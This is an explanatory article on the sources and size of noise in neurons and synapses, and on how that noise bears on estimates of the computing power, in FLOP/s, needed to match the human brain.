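# Neural noise and estimates of the brain's computing power in AI forecasting

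## Where noise in neurons comes from and how large it is

Neural noise is random disturbance in the signals that nerve cells carry. It matters to AI forecasting because some forecasters estimate how much computing power would match a human brain. They measure that power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, performed each second on floating-point numbers (the format computers use for quantities with a fractional part). Simulating every molecule in the brain would take an enormous number of these operations. But if the random motion of molecules already makes a signal imprecise, a model probably does not need to reproduce that signal more precisely than the noise allows. How far this reasoning applies depends partly on how large the noise is and where it enters.

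A neuron, or nerve cell, maintains a voltage across its membrane. When that voltage rises past a threshold, the cell fires a spike (an action potential), a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels along a thin fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, junctions where an arriving spike changes the voltage of another neuron, usually by releasing a chemical transmitter. The currents that produce these voltage changes flow through ion channels, which are protein pores in the membrane. Each channel jumps between several distinct states, some open and some closed. Heat drives these jumps, as *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* (2014) explains, and each takes less than a microsecond. In the channels that produce spikes, the membrane voltage changes only the odds of a jump, so whether a given channel opens at a given instant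 is a matter of chance.

### Noise and variability

If an experimenter gives a neuron the same stimulus many times, its spikes come at slightly different times on each trial, with differences on the order of milliseconds or less. Variability means any such difference between responses, whatever its cause, while noise means only random disturbance that is not part of a signal. Noise produces variability, but a fully deterministic system can produce it too. A neural circuit does not start two trials in exactly the same state, and if its dynamics are sensitive to the starting state, a tiny initial difference can grow into a large difference in the response. Responses may also vary because the animal is more alert on one trial than on the next, or because another part of the brain sends input that nobody is recording.

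An irregular train of spikes could come from a noisy neuron or from one that encodes information very efficiently, and statistics alone cannot distinguish the two. Claude Shannon's theory of information implies that the output of a code that packs in as much information as possible will look random, because any regularity would waste capacity. A well-compressed computer file looks random for the same reason.

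The Fano factor, a common measure of variability, is the variance of a quantity divided by its mean. For neurons, the quantity is usually the number of spikes in a fixed window of time. A neuron that fires the same number of spikes on every trial has a Fano factor of 0. A Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a given rate, has a Fano factor of 1. For a neuron that fires 10 spikes on average, a Fano factor of 1 means a standard deviation of about 3.2 spikes, and a Fano factor of 0.2 means about 1.4.

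The Fano factors of cortical neurons range from close to 0 to 1 or more, often within the same region, and a single neuron's Fano factor can change with the stimulus. *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* (2026) reports that in the primary visual cortex of macaques, firing rates rose and Fano factors fell in every layer as a visual stimulus grew from 0.1 degrees to the full size of a neuron's receptive field (the patch of the visual scene to which the neuron responds). This does not fit a Poisson process, whose Fano factor stays at 1 whatever the rate. Forecasters therefore have no single noise level for cortical neurons to look up, and how much of the variability is noise is a separate question.

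### The senses

Some of the randomness comes from outside the nervous system. Photons reach the eye at random times, following a Poisson process. A receptor that catches 100 photons on average will typically catch about 10 more or fewer, an error of 10%; with an average of 10,000 photons, the error is 1%. This puts a physical limit on how well an eye can detect contrast in dim light. Smell and taste have the same problem, because molecules diffuse to the receptors at random times and receptor proteins register their number imprecisely. The receptor cell then amplifies a faint event into an electrical signal. This also amplifies the noise, and the chemical reactions involved add more.

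Later stages cannot recover what the receptor has lost. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this exact. Suppose that a receptor signal Y depends on a stimulus X, and that the rest of the nervous system computes Z from Y alone. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another. The inequality holds even if every step after the receptor is free of noise. Animals accordingly spend a lot on the first step. A fly's photoreceptors take 10% of the energy that it uses at rest, and the optics of its eyes make up more than 20% of its flight payload.

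### Ion channels and thin axons

The largest source of electrical noise inside a neuron is channel noise, which comes from the random opening and closing of ion channels. Thermal noise, which any electrical resistance produces, is about a thousand times smaller.

A neuron has a great many channels, but when only a small fraction of them are open, the relative size of channel noise depends on how many are open rather than on the total. Suppose that N channels act independently and that each is open with probability p. The number of open channels then has a mean of Np and a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). Its coefficient of variation (CV), the ratio of standard deviation to mean, is √((1 − p)/(Np)). When p is small, this is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the mean number of open channels.

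Sodium channels, which drive the spike, open as the voltage rises, but most are still closed at the spike threshold. Past the threshold, each opening raises the voltage and makes further openings more likely, so the rest open rapidly. In a hypothetical patch of membrane with 10,000 channels, the CV of the number open is 10% at threshold, if 1% are open, and 1% at the peak of the spike, if half are open. Stochastic simulations of real neurons also show that the timing precision of a spike depends on the small number of channels open at threshold and hardly at all on the large number open at the peak. Weak stimuli produce the least precise spikes, because a few more or fewer open channels can then determine when the voltage reaches the threshold.

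Small cells are noisier for two reasons. A small piece of membrane holds fewer channels, and it has a higher electrical resistance, so the current through one open channel shifts the voltage further. Physiologists did much of their classic work on the squid's giant axon, which can be a millimetre thick. The fluctuations average out in an axon that size, so its membrane looks deterministic. Mammalian axons can be thousands of times thinner. The parallel fibres of the cerebellum average 0.2 micrometres across, and the axon branches that make up most of the cortex's local wiring average 0.3. In axons thinner than 0.3 micrometres, a single sodium channel that opens by chance can set off a spike without any input. These false spikes become exponentially more frequent as the diameter shrinks, which makes axons thinner than 0.08 to 0.10 micrometres useless for communication. The corresponding limit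 for cell bodies is about 3 micrometres.

The noise limit on axon diameter matches the thinnest axons in nature less closely than it once seemed to. The apparent match was a good reason to believe the limit. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2008) reported in WIRED that axons could shrink to 0.06 micrometres if packing were the only constraint, so noise seemed to be what stopped them. But *Axon and Myelin Morphology in Animal and Human Spinal Cord* (2017) lists older counts with fibres down to 0.05 micrometres in the rat and the cat. *Morphology of mitochondria in spatially restricted axons revealed by cryo-electron tomography* (2018), which used hippocampal neurons that were frozen rather than chemically fixed, gives an average axon diameter of 0.081 micrometres, right at the supposed limit, and a minimum of 0.033.

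Griswold, Bonilla-Quintana and colleagues (2024), in *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function*, found that thin axons in the mouse brain are shaped like strings of pearls, with swellings about 0.2 micrometres wide joined by necks about 0.06 micrometres wide. Chemical fixatives, which most earlier anatomists used, smooth this shape away. The finding is the biggest complication for the limit, because it means that parts of working axons are well below it. It doesn't refute the limit, because the simulations behind it assumed axons of uniform width, and a neck less than half a micrometre long between two swellings may not behave like a long cable of the same diameter. Griswold and colleagues modelled how the pearls change the speed of a spike, but not how noisy a pearled axon is.

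Channel noise also disturbs spikes as they travel along the axon. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated an axon 0.2 micrometres across, with about a million individual channels, and fed the same stimulus into it 60 times. Only the random numbers governing the channels differed between trials, so all the variability in the output was channel noise. The standard deviation of spike timing grew from 0.38 milliseconds where the spikes started to about 0.6 milliseconds two millimetres further on, by which point some had split into groups that arrived several milliseconds apart. At that distance, about a quarter of the information per spike had been lost, and a receiving neuron would need a window of at least 2 to 3 milliseconds to detect coincident spikes.

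The cause is again that too few channels are open at the critical moment. A spike advances because current flows ahead of it inside the axon and lifts the next stretch of membrane towards the threshold. This current is small, and early in the spike's rise the current's random fluctuations are about as large as the current itself, so the spike's speed varies as it travels. Occasionally several channels ahead of the spike happen to be open at once, and the spike jumps forward by a few hundred micrometres.

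Channel noise stops spikes much less often than it shifts their timing. Once the voltage has passed the threshold, a spike can fail only if a large number of channels stay shut at once. Channel noise stops fewer than 3% of spikes even in very thin axons, and Faisal and Laughlin counted under 1% in their simulations. Experimenters have reported failure rates of 5 to 80% in thicker axons, where channel noise is far too weak to explain them. More likely, some mechanism blocks particular spikes as part of the neuron's computation. If so, a model that treated those failures as noise would leave out part of what the neuron does.

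Radivojevic, Franke and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking individual action potentials throughout mammalian axonal arbors*, grew rat cortical neurons on a chip with 11,011 electrodes, triggered spikes near the cell body and timed them along the axon's branches. They measured a timing error of about 0.1 milliseconds over one millimetre, at the bottom of the range of 0.1 to 1 milliseconds that Faisal and Laughlin gave for thin axons in general, and saw no failures in more than 8 million spikes. The simulated 0.2-micrometre axon was noisier. Its timing error rose from 0.38 to 0.6 milliseconds over two millimetres. If errors along the way are independent, their variances add, and this rise works out at roughly 0.33 milliseconds for a single millimetre, three times the measured value. Part of the gap may come from the model, which in that run used squid channels at squid temperatures. Part may also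 come from the cultures, since Griswold and colleagues found that axons grow thicker in a dish than in brain tissue, and thicker axons are less noisy.

### Synapses and muscles

When a spike reaches a synapse, it opens calcium channels, and the calcium can cause a vesicle, a small packet of transmitter, to fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. The transmitter diffuses across the gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. Each of these steps is partly random. Vesicles also fuse spontaneously, without a spike, and the tiny currents this produces led Bernard Katz and his collaborators to discover that transmitter comes in packets.

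Synapses very often release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. The probability of release at synapses in the brain ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, according to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (2020), and experiments in living animals point to the low end. If a synapse releases either one vesicle or none, with release probability p, the CV of its output is √((1 − p)/p). The CV is 0.5 when p is 0.8 and 2 when p is 0.2, so at the low end the standard deviation of the output is twice its mean. This formula is too simple for the many synapses that can release several vesicles almost at once, according to *Parsing Out the Variability of Transmission at Central Synapses* (2019). The release probability also changes with recent activity, so it may carry a signal even though each release is random.

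The size of the response also varies among spikes that release a vesicle. The usual estimate is about 2,000 transmitter molecules per vesicle, but it is uncertain. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, lists one value of 1,790, based on an assumed concentration, and another of 3,640, from 1986 experiments on rats (*Number of glutamate molecules in synaptic vesicle in brain cortex*). *Counting the number of glutamate molecules in single synaptic vesicles* (2019) reports a direct measurement of about 8,000.

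Random diffusion of these molecules across the gap gives the response a CV of 0.16. Variation in where the vesicle opens contributes more, a CV of 0.37, because some release sites are closer to the receptors than others. If these effects are independent, their combined CV is √(0.16² + 0.37²), or about 0.40. The dispute over molecule numbers matters little here, because even if a fuller vesicle halved the diffusion CV, the combined CV would fall only to 0.38. Vesicles also differ in size and filling, receptor channels open at random, and the number of receptors drifts over time. Experimenters typically observe a total CV above 0.2, so noise can account for all the variability of many synapses, although it need not, and some biochemical mechanisms may reduce the noise.

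Noise in the axon contributes to noise at the synapse. In the simulations in *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* (2014), random channel openings changed both the timing and the shape of spikes in axons up to a micrometre across. A wider spike keeps calcium channels open for longer, so it tends to release more transmitter.

Movement adds further noise. The variability of a muscle's force grows in proportion to the force. The motor neurons that control the most muscle fibres fire the slowest, so the twitches they cause stay separate instead of merging into a smooth pull, and any irregularity in their firing affects many fibres at once. In invertebrates, shifting spikes by a few milliseconds, or adding or removing a single spike, can change a muscle's length by up to 10%.

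### How much of the variability is noise

Physiologists agree that these sources exist, but not on what share of the recorded variability comes from them. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019) sets out the dispute for the cortex. Much of the variability could instead reflect input and brain states that the experimenter cannot see. Some sensory neurons fire with very precise timing, and cortical neurons in a dish respond reliably when an experimenter injects current directly into the cell body. But the injection bypasses the synapses, where chance plays a large part, so this reliability is weaker evidence against noise than it looks. The paper argues that noise causes a large part of cortical variability, because synaptic transmission depends on molecules in numbers too low for their randomness to average out.

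Even the ranking of noise sources depends on how noise is defined. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* (2017) ranks the random arrival of synaptic input first and channel noise second. But a cortical neuron receives input from thousands of synapses, and there is evidence that this input has meaningful structure, so what looks like noise in a recording from one cell may be signals from other cells.

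A newer method divides the variability differently. Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025), in *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability*, separated changes in a neuron's firing rate from the irregularity with which it produces spikes at a given rate. For a spike count N in a window of length T, with firing rate λ, their approximation is

Var(N) ≈ Var(λT) + φ·E[N] + (1 − φ²)/6,

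where E[N] is the mean count and φ measures the irregularity. A Poisson process has φ = 1 and a perfectly regular one has φ = 0. The researchers measured the mean and variance of the count in windows of two lengths, which gave them two equations to solve for φ and the rate variance. In monkeys, φ averaged 1.22 in the visual area V4, 0.68 in the lateral intraparietal area, which links the senses to action, and 0.51 in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. The common assumption that cortical neurons fire like Poisson processes fails for most of these cells, and outside the visual area it tends to overstate how irregular they are.

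Aghamohammadi and colleagues also checked the method on eight inhibitory neurons in awake mice, for which recordings of the membrane voltage gave an independent estimate of the firing rate. Irregular spike generation accounted for only about a quarter of the variability in the intervals between spikes, and changes in rate accounted for the rest. This still doesn't separate noise from signal, because a rate can change due to noise elsewhere in the network. In their simulations, φ depended on how the neurons were connected as well as on the cells themselves.

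Adding up the figures for single cells doesn't give the total noise in the brain, which depends on how the cells are wired together. Noise accumulates along chains and loops of neurons, while averaging over many cells removes some of it. The biologists who produced these figures wanted to know how nervous systems work despite noise, and did not express their results in FLOP/s. To convert a timing error of 0.1 milliseconds or a CV of 0.4 into a number of arithmetic operations, a forecaster has to make assumptions about what the brain computes and how a machine would do the same job.

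## How precisely a noisy brain can represent anything

Precision is the number of levels of a quantity that an observer could tell apart despite the noise. It is measured in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of that number, so 2 levels are 1 bit and 64 levels are 6 bits. If a quantity's range is R times the size of its noise, it has roughly R distinguishable levels, or log₂(R) bits.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who in 1999 doubted that R exceeds 100 for any variable in a neuron, such as its membrane voltage or calcium concentration. Since log₂(100) is about 6.6, Koch put the resolution at 6 to 7 bits. This is an expert's judgement of the upper limit, and the real figure could be much lower.

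A more careful conversion uses Shannon's formula for a Gaussian channel:

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N),

where S is the variance of the signal, N is the variance of the noise (engineers call these powers), and C is the most information that one reading can carry. The formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, adds to the signal, and stays the same size whatever the signal is. The signal reaches C only if its own values follow a bell curve too. When S/N is large, the formula agrees with the simple rule, provided that R is a ratio of standard deviations. But suppose that a voltage is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 noise units. Its standard deviation is only 29 units, and the formula then allows at most 4.9 bits. The simple rule is generous because a reader will often confuse levels that are only one noise unit apart.

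Both figures are for a single reading. Bits per second also depend on the number of independent readings per second, which is 2B for a signal with no frequencies above B cycles per second. The formula fits badly where noise grows with the signal, as it does for photon counts, muscle force and synapse sizes. Counting the levels directly works better in those cases.

### Synapses

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how many levels of strength can be distinguished among synapses in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Most excitatory synapses there sit on dendritic spines, small bulges on the branches that receive a neuron's input, and the volume of a spine's head correlates well with the strength of its synapse. The researchers reconstructed a block of tissue about 6 micrometres across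 using electron microscopy and looked for places where one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of incoming spikes and responses, so they should be the same size if experience sets synaptic strength precisely.

The paired synapses were nearly the same size. Across 17 pairs, some of them from two other rats, the median CV within a pair was 0.083, and small synapses matched as closely as large ones. Synapses from one axon onto different dendrites had a CV of 0.39 and were no more alike than random pairs. Spine heads varied in volume by a factor of 60 overall. With a CV of 0.083, the spreads around two sizes 17% apart overlap by about 31%, which the researchers took as the threshold for telling them apart. The number of 17% steps in a factor of 60 is ln(60)/ln(1.17), or 26, and log₂(26) is 4.7 bits. Doubling the spacing, so that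 neighbouring sizes hardly overlap, only reduces the count to about 14 sizes, or 3.8 bits.

Bartol and colleagues call 4.7 bits a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines would make the pairs look less alike than they are. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues got a lower estimate from the same tissue in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024). They sorted 288 spine heads into bins as wide as the median CV, which they now put at 0.12 based on 10 pairs, and found 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. That would be 4.59 bits if all sizes were equally common, and 4.1 bits given how common each one actually was. The CV may have risen from 0.083 mostly because the formula changed. With only two values in each sample, dividing by n − 1 instead of n raises the standard deviation by a factor of √2, and 0.083 × √2 is 0.117. But if 0.12 is the better figure,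 the 2015 method would give 19 sizes and 4.2 bits, so 4.7 is not a firm minimum.

*Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, from the same group, reports that capacity grows after long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of synapses that follows intense activity. A synapse's precision may therefore depend on its history. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, found that the spread of spine sizes in several mammalian species holds nearly as much information as it could. This fits the 89% efficiency that Samavat and colleagues calculated for the rat. But a wide spread of sizes is useful for storage only if some process controls each spine's size.

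*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022), a study of the cortex, casts some doubt on that. It also compared synapses that share both cells, and it splits synapse size into a binary part, roughly large or small, and a graded part. Paired synapses matched in the binary part but hardly at all in the graded part. This suggests that shared activity determines about one bit of a synapse's size, and the rest may be drift. Synapses drift even when drugs have silenced the network. *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process* (2014) describes large synapses shrinking and small ones growing, on average, within 15 to 24 hours. The hippocampus may be more precise than the cortex, but 17 pairs is a small sample on which to base a figure for the whole brain.

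Other estimates are lower still. Carlsmith lists evidence for 0.25 bits, about 1 bit, and 3 to 5 bits per synapse. He also cites a 2013 paper in which Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli note that some synapses may have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Lahiri and Ganguli also cite contrary evidence from an experiment in which single hippocampal synapses changed strength gradually.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The logarithm of the number of possible states is the information an ideal observer could get by inspecting the synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) contrasts this with what a network can store and then retrieve through its own spikes. In standard models of associative memory, the second figure is slightly under 1 bit per synapse. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*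 (2008), the information that a large set of two-state synapses can store rises only as the square root of their number. The theory is still unsettled, and *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) presents its framework for measuring what connections hold as the first of its kind. Biologists still use the higher figure, which comes from counting states. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (2026) multiplies 10¹⁴ synapses by about 5 bits to get an upper bound on the brain's capacity.

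A precisely stored strength does not make for precise transmission. A synapse is rather like a biased coin, where the bias can have an exact value although each toss comes up only heads or tails. If a synapse releases transmitter with probability p, averaging its output until the CV falls to a chosen value takes

n = (1 − p)/(p × CV²)

spikes. For p = 0.2 and a CV of 0.083, n is 581, which takes nearly ten minutes at one spike per second. Bartol and colleagues used this sum to work out how long a synapse must average its activity in order to set its size so exactly, and suggested that slow chemical reactions in the spine do the averaging. The same arithmetic applies to reading the strength back, and they accept that a single spike cannot do it. The 4.7 bits therefore describe what the synapse stores, and one transmission conveys far less.

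### Spike times

A neuron could signal through the number of spikes it fires in some period (a rate code) or through the timing of each spike (a timing code). If spikes arrive as randomly as photons do, measuring a firing rate to within 10% takes 100 spikes. A neuron firing 10 times a second needs 10 seconds for that, which is far too slow for most behaviour, so a rate code needs many neurons. A timing code can carry more information per spike. If a spike can fall anywhere in a 10-millisecond window and its timing error is 1 millisecond, the simple rule gives log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. Singh and Levy got a similar figure, about 3.0 bits per spike, from a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron that signals by the interval between spikes.

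Neurons can time their spikes precisely when their input fluctuates. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995), Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski injected current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. Under constant current, the spike times drifted apart between trials, but when the current fluctuated as real synaptic input does, the same neurons repeated their spikes to within a millisecond. Channel noise can explain both results, because a constant current keeps the voltage near the threshold for longer, where the noise matters most. The model neuron in *Capacity and Robustness of Stochastic Neuron Models*, whose channels open randomly, reproduces the reliability and precision of real cells fairly well.

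Mainen and Sejnowski bypassed the synapses, so their result shows only what the spike generator can do. Michael London and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, worked with living rats. They made one neuron fire a single extra spike and estimated that this caused about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. A disturbance that multiplies like this soon spreads through the network, and by their calculation it makes each neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. A cortical neuron's voltage has to rise only about 20 millivolts from rest to reach the threshold, so by the simple rule it could hold between 2 and 3 bits about the stimulus at any moment, well under Koch's ceiling. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex must either use a rate code or rely on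 large, sudden surges of input that override the noise, and they saw very few such surges.

Romain Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, objected to this kind of inference because variable responses need not be random. He argued that the question is whether the rate or the individual spikes have a causal role, and that an observer cannot settle it by correlating each of them with the stimulus. The experiment gives his objection some support, because if one added spike produces 28 more, then individual spikes have large effects, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only the average rate matters.

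London and colleagues make a strong case that the cortex cannot reproduce the same detailed spike pattern every time the same stimulus appears. But the relative timing of spikes within a single trial could still matter. Cortical neurons can detect spikes that arrive within about a millisecond of each other, and experimenters have linked spike timing at that scale to both perception and movement. Different parts of the brain may well use different codes.

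### Populations

Averaging across neurons can recover much of the precision that single cells lack. A neuron whose signal ranges over four times its noise has a precision of log₂(4), or 2 bits. Averaging n such neurons that carry the same signal with independent noise leaves the signal unchanged and reduces the noise by a factor of √n. With 100 neurons, the noise falls tenfold, which adds log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, for a total of 5.3 bits.

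Real neurons share inputs, so their errors tend to move together. If every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of c, and each neuron's noise has variance σ², the variance of the average is

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/n).

As n grows, the second term vanishes and the first remains. With c = 0.1, the variance never falls below a tenth of its single-neuron value, which is what averaging 10 independent neurons would give. Averaging can therefore add at most ½ log₂(10), or about 1.7 bits, and the first 100 neurons already provide 1.6 of those.

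This sum assumes that all the neurons respond to the stimulus the same way. Suppose instead that one neuron fires more when a line tilts left and another fires more when it tilts right. A later stage that subtracts one rate from the other cancels noise that raises both together. Shared noise limits precision only when it changes the population's activity the way a change in the stimulus would. The average correlation between pairs of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how much a population can represent.

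Wiring determines how much noise neurons share. When one neuron sums N inputs, the signal grows in proportion to N. Independent noise grows only as √N, but perfectly correlated noise grows as fast as the signal. In a chain of neurons that each add the same amount of noise, the total noise grows as the square root of the chain's length, so ten stages would reduce precision by about 1.7 bits if nothing corrected the errors along the way. Loops are the worst case because noise that returns to its source becomes correlated, and averaging cannot remove correlated noise.

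Those rules describe neurons that pass on a smoothly varying voltage and add their inputs linearly, and most neurons do neither. A threshold lowers the CV by blocking small fluctuations, while multiplying two noisy signals raises it. In many neurons, doubling the input less than doubles the output, which reduces the noise passed on. Nervous systems can also send copies of a signal along several axons and combine them at the far end. Each inner hair cell in the ear drives 10 to 30 nerve cells, which would add 1.7 to 2.5 bits if the noise in each were independent. Combining the copies helps only if the hair cell transmits its signal reliably, and it has a specialised synapse for doing so.

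Oleg Rumyantsev and colleagues (2020) tested these ideas in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, using a microscope with 16 laser beams to record large populations of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. They found that correlated noise limited the information in groups of 800 to 1,300 neurons. The largest pattern of shared noise did not contribute to this limit, because it changed the population's activity in a way that no change of stimulus would. The patterns that limited the information were about ten times smaller. In the simple averaging model, a limit that starts to matter at around 1,000 neurons corresponds to a c of roughly 0.001 and a gain of about 5 bits, compared with 1.7 bits if c were 0.1.

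In *High-precision coding in visual cortex* (2021), Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the same part of the mouse brain. From this activity, a computer could distinguish gratings whose angles differed by only 0.35 degrees. Orientations span 180 degrees, so this corresponds to roughly 500 levels, or 9 bits, which is more than Koch allowed for any single variable in a neuron. Mice did almost 100 times worse in behavioural tests, which corresponds to 2 to 3 bits.

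The two groups agree that populations of neurons are far more precise than single neurons, but they disagree about whether noise in the visual cortex limits what a mouse can see. Rumyantsev and colleagues found a limit consistent with the animals' visual acuity, while Stringer and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck lies in later stages that make poor use of a very good signal. They used different tasks and numbers of neurons, so both could be right about what they measured. Some limit must exist either way, because the cortex cannot hold more information about an image than the eye delivers. Stringer's computer also had an advantage over the mouse, because it was trained specifically to read those neurons for that task.

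### Noise or poor inference

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) had already offered a reason to expect a gap like the one Stringer and colleagues found. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, they argued that in complex tasks most of the variability in behaviour comes from the brain's imperfect methods of drawing conclusions, and only a little from noise inside it. Their simplest example is a politician who hires two polling companies, one that questions 900 people a week and another that questions 100. The best estimate gives the first poll nine times the weight of the second, but the politician doesn't know the sample sizes and takes a plain average. If true support is a steady 60%, the best estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and the plain average 2.6. The bad weighting loses about 0.7 bits, although it adds no randomness of its own.

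The researchers then simulated a network that combines sight and sound to locate an object. Its neurons fired in a random, nearly Poisson way. The effect of this randomness faded as the network grew if the connections were the best possible, but if they gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, a large error remained however many neurons the researchers added. In another simulation, a detector was tuned to stripes of the wrong width and given a slightly noisy image. The mismatch accounted for more than 98% of the variability in its output.

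Beck and colleagues think that approximations like these are unavoidable in hard problems. For example, the time needed to identify every odour in a mixture exactly grows exponentially with the number of possible odours. If approximation is unavoidable, very precise parts bring little benefit, because a crude calculation will degrade even a good sensor's signal. They suggest that this is why the optics of the eye are so poor.

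The argument has a weak point in its treatment of noise. In the network simulation, each neuron fires independently, which guarantees that the noise will average out. Shared noise of the harmful kind would not average out. Noise and poor inference also don't always contribute separately. In the stripe example, the wrong detector amplifies noise that is already in the image, and its output would not vary without that noise. Beck and colleagues acknowledge this and give a different example for the noiseless case, in which a program misreads a clean handwritten 2 as a 3 because it approximates the shapes of digits too crudely.

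In simple tasks, however, noise probably does explain most of the errors. When people combine two senses to judge a single quantity, they weight each sense roughly according to its reliability, and the scatter in their answers is close to what independent noise in each sense would produce. Beck and colleagues expect this, because they claim that poor inference causes a larger share of errors as problems get harder. Recognising an object or planning a movement is much harder than combining two cues, so poor performance at those harder tasks is weak evidence that the neurons involved are imprecise.

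## Whether noise limits how much computing the brain does

Some researchers argue that noise sets an upper limit on the computing power (in FLOP/s) needed to match a human brain. They reason that because neural signals have limited precision, detail finer than the noise cannot reliably affect what the brain achieves, so a model can leave it out.

Simulating a brain in less detail could take far less computing power. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail. Their figures ranged from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that includes the random behaviour of single molecules.

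Sandberg made the argument from noise in *Feasibility of Whole Brain Emulation* (2013). He pointed out that channel noise shifts spikes by up to milliseconds and that noise limits both perception and movement. He reasoned that a brain whose functioning depended on microscopic details would behave erratically. Carlsmith reports that various experts think noise may provide an upper bound, but his passage on "noise bounds" is two sentences long, and he writes that he is not sure how to identify the bound and has not tried. The endnote quotes Sandberg on how large the noise is. Carlsmith's own figures for the brain come from other calculations.

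### Carlsmith's estimate

The calculation that Carlsmith trusts most uses what he calls the mechanistic method, which means counting the neural events that a model must reproduce and multiplying by the FLOPs that each one costs. The main event is a spike arriving at a synapse:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spike per second) × (1 to 100 FLOPs) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The firing rate is low because spikes take a lot of energy. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each cortical neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The low figure of 1 FLOP represents a single addition, in which the strength of the synapse changes the voltage of the receiving neuron. The high figure of 100 FLOPs also covers the rise and fall of the current through a synapse, which another researcher put at 40 FLOPs, and complications that Carlsmith may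 have missed. He allows a similar amount for learning.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. In a discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author estimated that about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, but thought that the necessary algorithms were still unknown.

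A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith assumes it does this at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived, so the amount of computing depends heavily on the length of the step.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, two short equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
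| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the currents through the membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |

The most demanding model needs 12,000 times as much computation as the least demanding. Shorter time steps account for a factor of 100 and longer equations for a factor of 120. Noise in spike timing is relevant only to the length of the steps. If spike times vary randomly by a millisecond, steps of 0.1 milliseconds seem unnecessarily short, although Carlsmith also cites a 1998 study in which simulated networks of simple neurons needed very short steps to synchronise correctly. Long steps restrict all spikes in the network to the same evenly spaced times, which is a different kind of error from random variation in timing.

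The choice matters even more at synapses. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 1 FLOP per update. Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on his decision to count spikes.

Noise does affect some of Carlsmith's other judgements. He guesses that 8-bit numbers are adequate, because estimates of the precision of synapses and voltages fall below that. He expects the random release of transmitter to take little computation to imitate, since a model can draw from a simple probability distribution. However, the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it is an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complex ways. Carlsmith also suspects that in many cases, though not all, a model needs only firing rates, because brains keep working when noise shifts the timing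 of their spikes.

Noise also affects how researchers judge whether a model of a neuron is good enough, because they often compare the model's errors with the neuron's own variability from trial to trial. In one study that Carlsmith lists, a fairly simple model matched 50% of a real neuron's spikes. The researchers then divided this by a measure of how well the neuron reproduced its own spikes, which raised the score to 72%. This correction is reasonable if the variability is noise, but if it comes from inputs that nobody recorded, the correction counts some of the model's real errors as noise, and a model that passes the test may be too simple.

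### Detail finer than the noise

When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered a single spike in a large brain simulation, the whole network's firing pattern reorganised within half a second. Real brains constantly absorb disturbances this small and still perform their tasks, so there must be many firing patterns that work equally well. A model could never predict a particular brain's spikes for long, but it doesn't need to in order to match the brain's abilities.

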